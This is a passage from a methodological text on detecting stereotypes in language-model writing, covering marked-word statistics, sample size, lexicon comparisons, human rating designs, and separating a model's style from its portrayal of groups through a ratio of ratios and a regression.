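Collecting another 100 human texts takes money and weeks of work, while a researcher can generate another 10,000 with a model in an afternoon. With enough text, almost any difference in word use becomes statistically significant.

Suppose a model uses "kind" 11 times in 9,000 words about one group and 10 times in 9,000 words about another (invented counts). The log-odds ratio is 0.10 and the z-score, without a prior, is 0.22. With 100 times as much text at the same rates, the counts are 1,100 and 1,000. The log-odds ratio is still 0.10, but the z-score rises to 2.18. With 1,000 times as much text, it rises to 6.9. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the amount of text, it can be large even when the difference is too small for a reader to notice.

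Kilgarriff argued that two large collections of human text never use a word exactly equally often, so a test with a large enough sample will always reject the hypothesis that they do. Testing over texts does not solve this problem, because it corrects for clustering but does not filter out trivial differences. Sample size also affects comparisons between studies. If one study finds 40 marked words for a group and another finds 400, the second may simply have generated more text.

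The log-odds ratio stabilizes as the sample grows, so it is the better measure of how differently the model writes about the two groups. Mildenberger recommends filtering the list by significance and ranking it by the size of the difference. He uses base-2 logarithms, so each additional unit means a doubling of the ratio. A researcher can also decide before looking at the data that ratios below some threshold, such as 1.5, are too small to matter, and keep only words whose whole confidence interval lies above it.

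Generating more model text narrows the interval up to a point. But when a study extends the score to all four cells of model and human text, the small human samples soon account for nearly all of the remaining uncertainty, so more model text barely narrows the interval further.

### When all the texts about a group are alike

Models may also write more uniformly about some groups than about others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, studied this with the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in July 2023. They asked it for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each combination of format, race or ethnicity, and gender, for a total of 52,000.

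To measure uniformity, they converted each text into numbers with a language model, much as Wang and colleagues did, and compared it with every other text from the same prompt. On average, texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about White Americans. The figure was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about men. Two stories about African American men began with the same words, "In a world divided by prejudice, he", then described the man's compassion and how he inspired others to embrace unity.

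Shared topics explain part of the result. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, assigned 42 percent of the texts about African Americans mainly to topics of hardship and adversity, compared with under 4 percent of those about White Americans. But when Lee and colleagues told the language model not to mention hardship, the gaps remained, at 0.15 for African Americans, 0.16 for Asian Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. Short stories about a chef cooking for a loved one showed the same pattern.

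The study is also an example of overstated certainty. Each set of 500 texts yields 124,750 pairs, so Lee and colleagues analysed almost 13 million similarities. These are far from independent, because each text is involved in 499 of them, but the main analysis treated them as separate observations. As a result, the small gender difference had a test statistic of 79, where about 2 would count as significant. Within Asian and White Americans, the gender difference changed direction depending on the program used to measure similarity, yet it was highly significant in both directions. The racial differences are more convincing because they kept the same direction with all seven ways of measuring similarity.

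Lee and colleagues had no human texts from the same prompts, so they could not show that the model was more uniform than people. They also tested a model that is now old. When Lutz and colleagues tested newer models, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were instead the least varied of the racial and ethnic groups, so the ranking may depend on the model or the prompt.

Uniform wording can create marked words even when a theme is equally common in text about both groups. In an invented example, a model mentions inner strength 40 times in 9,000 words about each group. It always uses "resilient" for the target group. For the comparison group, it uses "resilient" 4 times and six other words, such as "tough", "steady" and "determined", 6 times each. With a prior count of 1 for each word, "resilient" has a z-score of 4.45 and becomes a marked word for the target group. The other six words each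 score 1.82 for the comparison group, below the threshold of 1.96. The model describes both groups as strong and uses a wider vocabulary for the comparison group, but the list of marked words suggests that it associates only the target group with strength.

Resampling texts will not remove this effect, because the model would still use "resilient" more often for the target group in new samples. Adding up the words for a theme before comparing the groups shows whether the theme itself differs. Here the total is 40 for both groups. Reporting a measure of uniformity next to the word list also helps readers tell differences in what the model writes about from differences in how varied its wording is.

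### Checking the list with other scores

Cheng and colleagues checked their marked words against two other scores. The first was the weight their classifiers gave each word. Even without pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, the classifiers recognized the group in 96 percent of GPT-4's personas and 92 percent of GPT-3.5's when tested on texts outside their training data.

This accuracy is measured on new texts, so it is good evidence that the model's descriptions of different groups are easy to tell apart. The weights are harder to interpret. If "silky" and "smooth" nearly always occur together, a classifier may divide the weight between them or give most of it to one, so a frequent and distinctive word can rank low. Monroe and colleagues object to the whole approach because a classifier estimates the group from the words, while the researcher already knows the group and wants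 to know how it affects the words.

The second check, *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are and how much each word contributes. If p and q are a word's shares of the two sets of texts and m is the average of p and q, the word contributes

½ p log₂(p / m) + ½ q log₂(q / m)

This measure depends on both the ratio between the groups and how common the word is. Of the three words in the first table, "graceful" again ranks first, contributing nearly four times as much as "heirloom" and more than twelve times as much as "the". The measure has no standard error, so a researcher would have to shuffle texts to learn which contributions exceed chance. It also uses only the two sets being compared, while Cheng and colleagues' main score used the remaining texts as a prior.

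Monroe and colleagues offer an alternative, a Laplace prior, which sets the difference for most words to exactly zero. In Senate speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, it left only a handful of words with differences, all of them tiny. It gives short lists but takes much more computation.

The top words from Cheng and colleagues' three methods largely overlapped, so the choice of formula alone is unlikely to have produced the main words. But all three methods used the same personas, so a sampling accident would affect all three. A stricter check is to find marked words in one half of the texts and measure their log-odds ratios in the other half. Words that ranked high partly by luck will show smaller differences, or none, in the second half.

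## Deciding which distinctive words express stereotypes

A significance test finds words that a model uses more often for one group than for another, but it does not show why. Of the 27 marked words that Cheng and colleagues found for GPT-4's Asian personas, ten name places or nationalities, such as "korea" and "chinese". Thirteen describe bodies, including "petite" and "delicate", as well as "epicanthic" and "fold", which refer to a feature of many East Asian eyelids. The other four are "an", "neatly", "modern" and "heritage".

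A marked word can reflect a stereotype, a fact about the group, a topic that the identity label introduced, or an accident. "Epicanthic" mostly reflects a fact and "heritage" mostly a topic, while "an" is a side effect of grammar. Small samples also produce accidents. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, "dragon" was among the five words most distinctive of GPT-3.5's texts about men, possibly because of a couple of fantasy stories. The categories overlap, because a word can be accurate on average and still repeat a stereotype, as "petite" may for Asian women.

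Some designs rule out certain factual explanations. In *Marked Pedagogies*, four models commented on the same 600 student essays, with prompts that described the student differently. If the feedback changes with the student's race, the essay's content cannot be the reason. A persona isn't based on an essay or a real person, so to judge whether its words express stereotypes, researchers have looked them up in a stereotype lexicon, interpreted them using earlier scholarship, and asked people to rate them.

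### The lexicon behind the comparison with people

Cheng and colleagues' claim that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stereotyped more than people did rests on their lexicon count, not on marked words. The lexicon came from lists in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, for which Ghavami and Peplau (2013) asked American undergraduates to name attributes of ethnic groups, of women and men, or of combinations such as Black women.

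The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Sexism and Stereotypes* reprints some of these attributes, including "ghetto/unrefined", "criminals", "athletic", "loud" and "gangsters" for Black people, and "high status", "rich", "intelligent", "arrogant" and "privileged" for White people. When students described an ethnic group without a gender, the attributes they listed were closer to those listed for the group's men than for its women. A lexicon for Black people in general may therefore miss stereotypes of Black women.

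For each text, Cheng and colleagues calculated the percentage of words on the Black list and the percentage on the White list, then averaged each percentage across texts. The models' personas had higher percentages than the human texts. Within GPT-4's output, words from the Black list were more common in Black personas, and words from the White list were more common in White personas. In the output of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, however, White personas contained more words from the Black list than Black personas did.

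People used a wider range of the listed words than the models did, including hostile ones. Eleven listed words never appeared in the models' personas: "ghetto", "unrefined", "criminal", "gangster", "poor", "unintelligent", "uneducated", "dangerous", "vernacular", "violent" and "lazy". The models used only words that sound favourable, such as "tall" and "athletic", but used them often. The claim that the models "stereotype more" therefore holds only if one measures how often listed words occur, rather than how many different ones occur or how hostile they are.

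### How much of the claim survives

The GPT-3.5 result casts doubt even on that count. If the Black list measured stereotyping of Black people, a model's White personas should score lower on it than its Black ones. One of GPT-3.5's White personas begins, "A white man is generally tall and athletic". Most definitions would call this generalization a stereotype of White men, but the lexicon counts it as a stereotype of Black people. The students had listed "tall" for both White men and Black men.

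Cheng and colleagues single out "tall" and "athletic" in the lexicon comparison, but by their own test, neither is a marked word for Black personas in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Both words are on the two models' lists for men.

How often the models describe appearance may explain much of the rest. Many marked words describe bodies, and GPT-4's personas often list eyes, skin and hair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's words and a tenth of people's words belong to descriptions of appearance. Within those descriptions, both use listed words such as "tall" at a rate of 2 percent, and elsewhere neither uses any. The lexicon share is then 1 percent for the model and 0.2 percent for people. The model appears to stereotype five times as much, even though both use listed words at the same rate when describing appearance.

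Researchers could check this by calculating the lexicon share only within descriptions of appearance. They should also compare how much each group's texts describe appearance, because describing women's bodies more than men's may itself be stereotyped.

A difference of differences would remove the effect if the model described both groups' bodies equally often. GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black list for White personas than for Black personas, so this measure gives no evidence that it applied those stereotypes particularly to Black people. GPT-4 used more of these words for Black personas, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the gap was larger than the one in human text.

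The comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that words from these lists made up a higher share of the models' text than of people's, while the models used fewer different words from the lists and avoided the hostile ones. Cheng and colleagues treat the odd GPT-3.5 result as one reason to look beyond lexicons and search for marked words.

### The marked words for several groups

The table sets some of GPT-4's marked words beside attributes from the students' lists.

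| Group | Students' attributes | GPT-4's marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | have an attitude, loud, big butt, overweight, confident | strength, beautiful, braids, resilience, grace, crown |
| Asian women | intelligent, quiet, short, bad drivers, shy | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky, golden |
| Latina women | feisty, curvy, loud, attractive, good cooks | vibrant, curves, curvaceous, rhythm, indigenous |
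| Middle Eastern women | quiet, religious, covered, oppressed, conservative | hijab, abaya, modest, colorful, intricate |

Both columns include curves for Latina women and covering for Middle Eastern women, but GPT-4's column has no equivalent of "loud" or "have an attitude". The students gave "small build/petite" for White women, and the reprinted list has "short" for Asian women. Applying those lists literally would mean counting "petite" as a stereotype of White women, although it is one of GPT-4's most distinctive words for Asian women.

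The other scores support some of these words and add others. For GPT-3.5's Asian personas, "almond-shaped", "petite" and "smooth" were both marked words and among the classifier's ten most important words. "Spicy" was among the classifier's top words for Latina women but did not pass the significance test, so a researcher who relied on significance alone would have missed perhaps the plainest stereotype in the lists.

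Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns when they generated 30 stories for each of the 15 groups. The distinctive words included "martial arts" for Asian characters, and "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" for marked groups, especially women of colour. For the unmarked groups, the only significant words apart from explicit descriptors were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

### How praise can stereotype

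Almost all of this language is flattering. A standard program that scores sentiment from −1 to 1 gave GPT-4's personas an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93, and it rated none of the top marked words as negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that the words can still express stereotypes, and their main example is "resilience".

"Resilient" and "resilience" occur mostly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. Calling someone resilient implies that she has faced hardship. If model-written text routinely calls Black women resilient, hardship starts to look like a normal part of being a Black woman, and her capacity to bear it gets more attention than its causes. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the image of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. One possible reason, described in a W. W. Norton textbook, is that the image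 can make it harder for Black women to look after themselves and ask for help. The same textbook notes that the "model minority" image of Asian Americans, though complimentary, also brings academic and social pressure.

This is a good argument that praise can be a stereotype. It is weaker as evidence that personas cause harm, because the cited research concerns women who live with an expectation of strength, and reading a chatbot's description may have a much smaller effect. The argument also depends on what "strong" means in context. The word is on GPT-4's lists for Black, Latine and Middle Eastern personas, but also on its list for men, where it may describe a jaw or a build. Someone has to read the sentences to find out which kind of strength the word describes.

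### Can interpretation make any word look suspect?

A researcher with enough scholarship to draw on can find a stereotype in almost any word. For example, "neatly" is on GPT-4's list of distinctive words for Asian personas. The researcher could connect it with the stereotype of an orderly, hard-working model minority, but it might only describe how someone combs his hair.

Some of the interpretations in *Marked Personas* are hard to disprove. Cheng and colleagues connect "petite" and "smooth" with images of Asian women as exotic and submissive. They note that "fair" and "blond", which they call more objective, describe an ideal linked to white supremacy. GPT-3.5 had "independent" as a top word only for women and "powerful" only for Black personas, which contradicts old stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues argue that this still reinforces the stereotypes, because the model mentions power only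 for groups that have historically lacked it. They may be right, but if GPT-3.5 had never called a Black persona powerful, a critic could have counted the omission as a stereotype too, so its use of the word isn't evidence for their interpretation.

The argument about resilience is stronger. Scholars had described the Strong Black Woman stereotype long before GPT-4 existed, and their work predicts both the distinctive words and the group they describe. The counts did not contradict this prediction, as they would have if, for instance, "resilient" had been just as common for White men.

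Researchers can check whether they are reading stereotypes into the marked words. They can write down the themes they expect for each group before looking at the word lists. They can also mix the marked words with decoys, which are words of similar frequency that do not distinguish the groups, and give the mixed list to interpreters who do not know which words are which. Suppose the interpreters find a stereotype in 14 of 20 marked words. If they find one in only 3 of 20 decoys, the marked words do stand out from comparable words. If they find one in 12 of the decoys, the interpreters are supplying most of the meaning.

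### Comparing generated text with a survey

Researchers can survey people about a group instead of relying on their own judgement. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez surveyed 97 people about women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. They used the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth (such as "friendly" and "sincere") and competence (such as "capable" and "confident").

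The participants used a five-point scale to rate how society views each group, chose the most fitting word from a list, and added words of their own. GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model answered similar questions in August 2024. The models' ranking of the groups correlated strongly with the human ranking on competence and moderately on warmth, though each correlation uses only seven groups. The models' ratings were also more favourable overall, falling between 3 and 4, while people's fell between 2 and 4.

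People's answers were much harsher than the models'. For nonbinary people, the most common human answers were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5 gave "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". *Marked Personas* also found that people used hostile words that the model left out.

Ostrow and Lopez then had the models write descriptions and stories, using five prompts, three of which came from *Marked Personas*. They collected 50 texts per group, kept the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and linked these to warmth or competence in two steps:

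1. They looked each word up in a dictionary that psychologists had built for stereotype research. In the survey answers, this covered 45 percent of the different words.
2. For the remaining words, they used a language model to measure how close each word's meaning was to a set of warmth and competence terms, and counted it if the similarity exceeded 0.55.

The generated texts matched the survey less closely than the models' direct answers did, but the groups' relative competence still followed the survey. Reading the texts revealed more than the scores did. A nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and villagers called a bisexual character a deviant. All three models often used words about struggle when writing about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians.

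The two-dimensional scoring handles this kind of content poorly because it codes "resilient" and "courageous" as competence. A text that defines someone by the hardship they have survived therefore gets a higher competence score.

Ostrow and Lopez conclude that models amplify biases against sexual and gender minorities, but their data support only the weaker conclusion that the texts repeat themes from the survey. Showing amplification would require stories written by people from the same prompts, which they did not collect. The survey participants were also asked for society's view rather than their own, and only 2 percent of them were nonbinary, so the responses record what mostly binary people think others believe about nonbinary people. That is a reasonable way to identify a stereotype, but it does not show which portrayals nonbinary people find stereotyped.

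### Asking people and models to judge harm

*StereoTales* (2026) covers newer models and uses a much larger set of judgements. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to write stories. Each prompt gave one attribute of the main character, such as "non-binary", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, and encouraged the model to reveal other details about the character. Three smaller models then extracted the character's age, job, religion and other attributes from each story.

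Le Jeune and colleagues analyzed associations between two attributes rather than individual words. They kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a *lift* of at least 2. Lift is the second attribute's share among characters given the first, divided by its share among all characters. Characters in business, finance or law, for instance, were Jewish 8.8 times as often as characters overall. They found 1,580 associations, 784 of them when they pooled stories from all ten languages.

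The 247 British raters judged 50 associations each, so each association received about eight ratings. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and also answered whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data. *StereoTales* counts an association as harmful if its median harm rating was at least 4, which makes 118 of the 784 pooled associations harmful and 666 benign. Every model produced some of the harmful ones, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

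| Given attribute → attribute in the story | Models, of 23 | Mean harm rating | Frequent in reality, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in agriculture → illiterate | 5 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Lives in a city → childless | 5 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Non-binary → works in the arts | 23 | 3.88 | Yes |
| Low income → basic education | 23 | 3.86 | Yes |
| Jewish → works in business, finance or law | 9 | 3.86 | No |

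The best feature of the design is that it asks raters about harm and frequency separately. Raters could call a pattern both common and harmful, as they did for low income and basic education, so they didn't have to decide whether it was a fact or a stereotype. The frequency ratings are still only raters' opinions about how common a pattern is.

The individual scores are less reliable. Linking city life with childlessness has a worse mean score than linking Jews with finance, and it is hard to believe that it is the worse stereotype. With seven raters, one person answering 5 instead of 1 raises the mean by 0.57, which is more than the difference between their means. The median rule can also hide disagreement. Linking country life with retirement counts as harmful with a mean of only 2.9, because at least half the raters agreed it was harmful while others strongly disagreed.

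The same 23 models also rated each association three times. Their average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.62 (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). Noise in the human averages accounts for some of the gap from 1. Overall, models rated associations only 0.11 points less harmful than people did. They rated associations involving age, religion, immigration, education or income as less harmful, but those involving gender as slightly more harmful.

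A study that used only models as raters would be most lenient on education and income, which are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations. Models could still help sort a long list of words before people rate it.

The raters judged sentences about statistical patterns and never saw the stories. They could say that linking nonbinary people with the arts is harmful, but not whether a particular story about a nonbinary painter was a cliché.

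### Rating words without knowing the source or the group

The *StereoTales* raters knew which group each association concerned and that AI had written the stories. Their instructions included an example that "could be seen as reinforcing a harmful stereotype". A rater who distrusts AI, or who expects stereotypes about a particular group, may rate more harshly as a result. If raters comparing human and model text know who wrote each text, their ratings of the two can differ even when the texts are equally stereotyped.

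The panel's make-up also matters, since about 90 percent of the raters were White and 4 percent were Black. With about eight ratings per association, each association had 0.3 Black raters on average, so most associations about Africans probably had none. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly uniform panel to get a consistent reference point, and they accept that it will miss some stereotypes.

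A study of word use could hide both the source and the group as follows:

1. Take candidate words from human text as well as model text. Otherwise the list will lack the hostile words that only people use.
2. Add an equal number of decoys with similar frequency and the same part of speech.
3. Show each word in a short passage, with labels, names and gendered pronouns removed. Do not say who or what wrote it until the study is over.
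4. Ask which groups, if any, the description is a common stereotype of, and offer a list of groups that includes "none". Ask separately whether it would be demeaning or limiting, and whether it is accurate.
5. Ask raters to guess the group and whether a person or a model wrote the passage.
6. Recruit enough members of each target group to report their ratings separately from outsiders' ratings.
7. Fix the final list before counting its words in the four cells.

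Suppose 31 of 50 raters name Asian women for "petite", 7 for "neatly", and an average of 6 for the decoys (invented numbers). "Petite" then counts as a stereotype of Asian women, but "neatly" does not. If members of the group and outsiders disagree about a word, the study can do the count once with each set of ratings and report whether the result changes.

The blinding will be imperfect because a human reader, like Cheng and colleagues' classifier, can often recognize the group without a label, for instance from almond-shaped eyes. The guesses in step 5 show how often this happens, and researchers can check whether the ratings differ when raters guess correctly. Showing some words without a passage hides the group better, but a rater cannot tell whether "strong" describes a jaw or a person facing adversity, so this works best as an additional check.

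Researchers should count favourable and hostile stereotypes separately in each of the four cells. A single total could make people and a model look alike even if the people wrote "lazy" and the model wrote "resilient".

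## Separating stereotypes from the model's writing style

Even if raters recognize "vibrant" as a stereotype of Latina women, a model that often uses the word about them may use it just as often about other subjects. The four-cell design can separate stereotyping from style, but only if the model's style affects its texts about both groups in the same way.

### How models write about any subject

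Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared writing by six models with human writing on the same subjects. They collected 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Each model read the first passage and had to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers then compared the model's continuation with the author's second passage by counting 66 features of vocabulary and grammar that the linguist Douglas Biber used to describe registers.

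GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The gap was much larger for some single words. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23 percent of its texts. It used "intricate" 119 times as often. The smaller GPT-4o Mini used "vibrant" 92 times as often as people did.

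In the GPT-4 personas that Cheng and colleagues collected, "vibrant" was also a marked word for Latina women, and "intricate" was one for Middle Eastern women. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models, but the overlap suggests that a word can be part of both a model's general style and its portrayal of a group. A general habit of using "vibrant" would not by itself make the word more frequent for Latina women than for White people and men.

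*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) found similar words spreading through published science. Kobak and colleagues counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts contained each word, then compared the 2024 figures with a projection from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. Of the 454 words with unusual increases in 2024, they classified 379 by hand as style words, which could appear in an abstract on almost any topic. Nearly all the words with unusual increases during the pandemic were content words, such as "remdesivir". They estimate that at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts were processed with a model. Because the count also includes abstracts that were not, "delves" is probably overused more than 28-fold in model text.

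Newer models have a recognizable register too. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) gave nine models seven essay assignments that American students in grades 6 to 12 had already answered. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The study compared 70 essays by each model with 2,934 student essays that had earned one of the top two scores. All nine models used more rare word pairs than the students. The models also more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living one, as when Kimi K2.5 wrote that an "objection misunderstands" something. Clark and colleagues did not ask the models to write as students, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between adult and teenage prose.

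Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoided the mismatch in age by describing the situation in each prompt. They tested seven open models on conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, Reddit stories and BBC news. For each kind of text, they used 67 linguistic features to measure how far each model's writing was from human writing, and compared this with the distance between two random samples of human text. Every model was further from people than the human samples were from each other. The models again used nominalizations and participial clauses more often than people did, except in the stories by the two Qwen models. Other habits appeared in only one kind of text, and the order of the models changed from one kind to the next.

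A general list of "AI words" is therefore a poor correction for a study of personas. The correction should be estimated from personas written by the same model, because writing habits also differ between models and between versions. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) describes each model as having its own idiolect, the linguistic term for one person's way of speaking. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the hard-to-read features than its predecessor Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, so a correction estimated on Opus 5 would be wrong for Opus 5.5.

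### Happier words for every persona

A model's register also has an emotional tone. For *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, answered them as eight personas, such as a woman, a Hindu or a supporter of one of the two main parties. People who identified with those personas answered the same questions.

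Prama and colleagues scored the answers with a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the human answers 5.60. To see which words produced the difference, they used a *word shift graph*, which calculates each word's contribution as

(happiness score − 5) × (share of model text − share of human text)

A happy word that the model uses more often raises the average, and so does a sad word that it uses less often. In an invented example, a word with a score of 8 rises from 0.1 percent of human text to 0.3 percent of model text, while a word with a score of 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.1 percent. Each change adds 0.006 to the average. In the real answers, the models used "freedom", "harmony" and "support" more often than people did, and "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less often.

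The graph pools all eight personas, so it shows a general tilt towards happy words but nothing about any one group. A researcher who looked only at the Hindu personas might find "harmony" more often than in the human text and mistake this for a stereotype of peaceful Hindus. If the word is just as overused in the Muslim and Buddhist personas, it reflects the models' general tone. The dictionary may also misclassify some words. It counts "liberation" as happy, but several questions were about the Liberation War of 1971.

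When the measure is an average score, subtraction can separate tone from portrayal. If a model's answers averaged 6.2 for one group and 5.8 for another, while people's averaged 5.6 for both, the model would score 0.4 higher than people overall and would also have a gap of 0.4 between the groups that people do not have. Word frequencies need a slightly different calculation, because multiplication describes habits such as GPT-4o's use of "tapestry" better than adding a fixed amount to the word's frequency does.

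### The difference of differences

Assume that four quantities determine how often a word occurs:

- *b* is the rate at which people use the word about the comparison group.
- *g* is how many times as often people use it about the target group.
- *s* is how many times as often the model uses it as people do, whatever the group. This is the model's style.
- *e* is any extra factor that applies only when the model writes about the target group.

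The rates in the four cells are then *b* × *s* × *g* × *e* for the model on the target group, *b* × *s* for the model on the comparison group, *b* × *g* for people on the target group, and *b* for people on the comparison group. Dividing the model's two rates gives *g* × *e*, so the style factor disappears. Dividing people's two rates gives *g*. Dividing the first result by the second leaves *e*, the ratio of ratios. On the log scale, the divisions become subtractions:

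log *e* = log(model target rate / model comparison rate) − log(human target rate / human comparison rate)

The table applies this to two words with invented rates per 10,000 words.

| Word | Model, target | Model, comparison | People, target | People, comparison | Model's ratio | People's ratio | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tapestry | 20 | 18 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 |
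| heritage | 40 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |

The model uses "tapestry" 20 times as often as people do in texts about the target group, and also 20 times as often in texts about the comparison group. The ratio of these ratios is 1, so the excess comes from the model's writing style. The model uses "heritage" 6.7 times as often as people do in texts about the target group but only twice as often in texts about the comparison group, so it widens the gap between the groups by a factor of about 3.3. Ranking the words by overuse in texts about the target group alone would wrongly put "tapestry" above "heritage".

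As with any distinctive word, raters or earlier scholarship still have to establish whether "heritage" expresses a stereotype.

### How much human text the calculation needs

The variance of the log of this ratio is approximately the sum of one divided by each of the four counts. With 10,000 words per cell, the counts for "heritage" are 40, 4, 6 and 2, and the variance is

1/40 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.94

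The standard error, the square root of this variance, is 0.97. The natural logarithm of 3.33 is 1.20, so the z-score is about 1.24, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of ratios runs from 0.5 to 22, so the model might narrow the gap or widen it greatly. With 100,000 words per cell at the same rates, the z-score is about 3.92 and the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.1.

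Generating more model text helps only a little, because the two human cells contribute 0.67 of the total variance of 0.94. Even with unlimited model text, the z-score would rise only to 1.47. If all four cells are the same size, the expected z-score reaches 1.96 at about 25,000 words per cell, or 250 texts of 100 words. A study that size would still miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 51,000 words per cell.

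Small samples of human text also make it hard to conclude that a word is only style. With 100,000 words per cell, "tapestry" occurs 10 times in human texts about the target group and 9 times in human texts about the comparison group. Its ratio of ratios is 1, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.5, so the ratio between the groups could be more than twice as large in the model's text as in the human text. Adding up the counts for words on one theme, such as "heritage", "ancestors" and "traditions", gives larger counts and a narrower interval, but it doesn't show which word is responsible.

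These figures are optimistic because words cluster within texts. Bootstrapping whole texts within each cell and prompt gives a more accurate interval. Shuffling the group labels, as in the permutation test for two groups, is less suitable because it assumes that neither people nor the model distinguish between the groups, whereas the question is whether they do so to the same degree.

### The same comparison as a regression

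A regression can calculate the difference of differences while allowing for texts of different lengths, repeated words and several prompts. For one word, the model is

log(expected count in text *i*) = log *nᵢ* + β₀ + β₁*Mᵢ* + β₂*Tᵢ* + β₃*MᵢTᵢ* + *uᵢ* + *vₚ*

*nᵢ* is the number of words in the text. *M* is 1 if the language model wrote the text and 0 if a person did, and *T* is 1 if the text is about the target group and 0 if it is about the comparison group. The product *MT* is 1 only for model texts about the target group. Its coefficient, β₃, is the interaction between writer and group and equals the difference of differences. Raising *e* (the base of natural logarithms) to the power of each coefficient gives the following multipliers for the invented rates above.

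| Coefficient | Meaning | tapestry | heritage |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | The model's rate divided by people's, for the comparison group | 20 | 2 |
| β₂ | People's ratio between the groups | 1.11 | 3 |
| β₃ | Ratio of ratios | 1 | 3.33 |

The last two terms in the equation are *random effects*, which are adjustments assumed to follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The term for each text, *uᵢ*, allows for words clustering within a text. In the data of Reinhart and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. If people wrote several texts each, the equation also needs a random effect for each person.

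The prompt term, *vₚ*, allows some prompts to bring out a word more than others. The researcher should usually let β₃ vary between prompts too, because otherwise a large gap under one prompt can look like a general result. Five or six prompts are too few to estimate how much prompts vary, so with that few it is safer to give each prompt its own ordinary coefficients and look at them separately.

In personas of about 100 words, most counts are 0 or 1, so a logistic regression on whether the word appears gives much the same information as a regression on the counts and is easier to fit. With either regression, even ten thousand texts from one language model support conclusions only about that model. A claim about models in general requires texts from several models and adding a random effect for model.

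### When the subtraction misleads

The calculation removes style only if style multiplies a word's frequency by the same factor for both groups. Suppose one in ten of a model's 100-word personas ends with a stock sentence about heritage, regardless of the group. This adds 10 uses per 10,000 words to both groups' rates. If the model otherwise wrote like people, its rates would be 16 and 12 where people's are 6 and 2. The gap is still 4 uses per 10,000 words, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.33 and the ratio of ratios is 0.44. The model would seem to stereotype less than people do, although the stock sentence is the only difference. Reporting the four rates alongside the ratio lets a reader notice this.

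Style can also depend on the topic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model and people both use "tapestry" only when writing about culture. In those passages, the model uses it 50 times per 10,000 words and people use it 5 times, regardless of group. The model devotes 40 percent of its text about the target group to culture and 4 percent of its text about the comparison group, while people devote 10 and 5 percent. The overall rates for "tapestry" are then 20 and 2 for the model and 0.5 and 0.25 for people, so the ratio of ratios is 5. The model's choice of the word is style, but counting topics as well as words would show that it also brings up culture more when writing about the target group.

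Model text contains many words that rarely occur in human samples, so a comparison of word frequencies can depend on the number a researcher adds to each count to avoid zeros. In the English data of *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "additionally" occurs 421 times in GPT-4.1's continuations of news texts and never in the human ones. The word's published score matches the score obtained by adding 0.5 to each count, which makes the word 843 times as frequent in the model's text. Adding 0.1 would make it 4,211 times as frequent.

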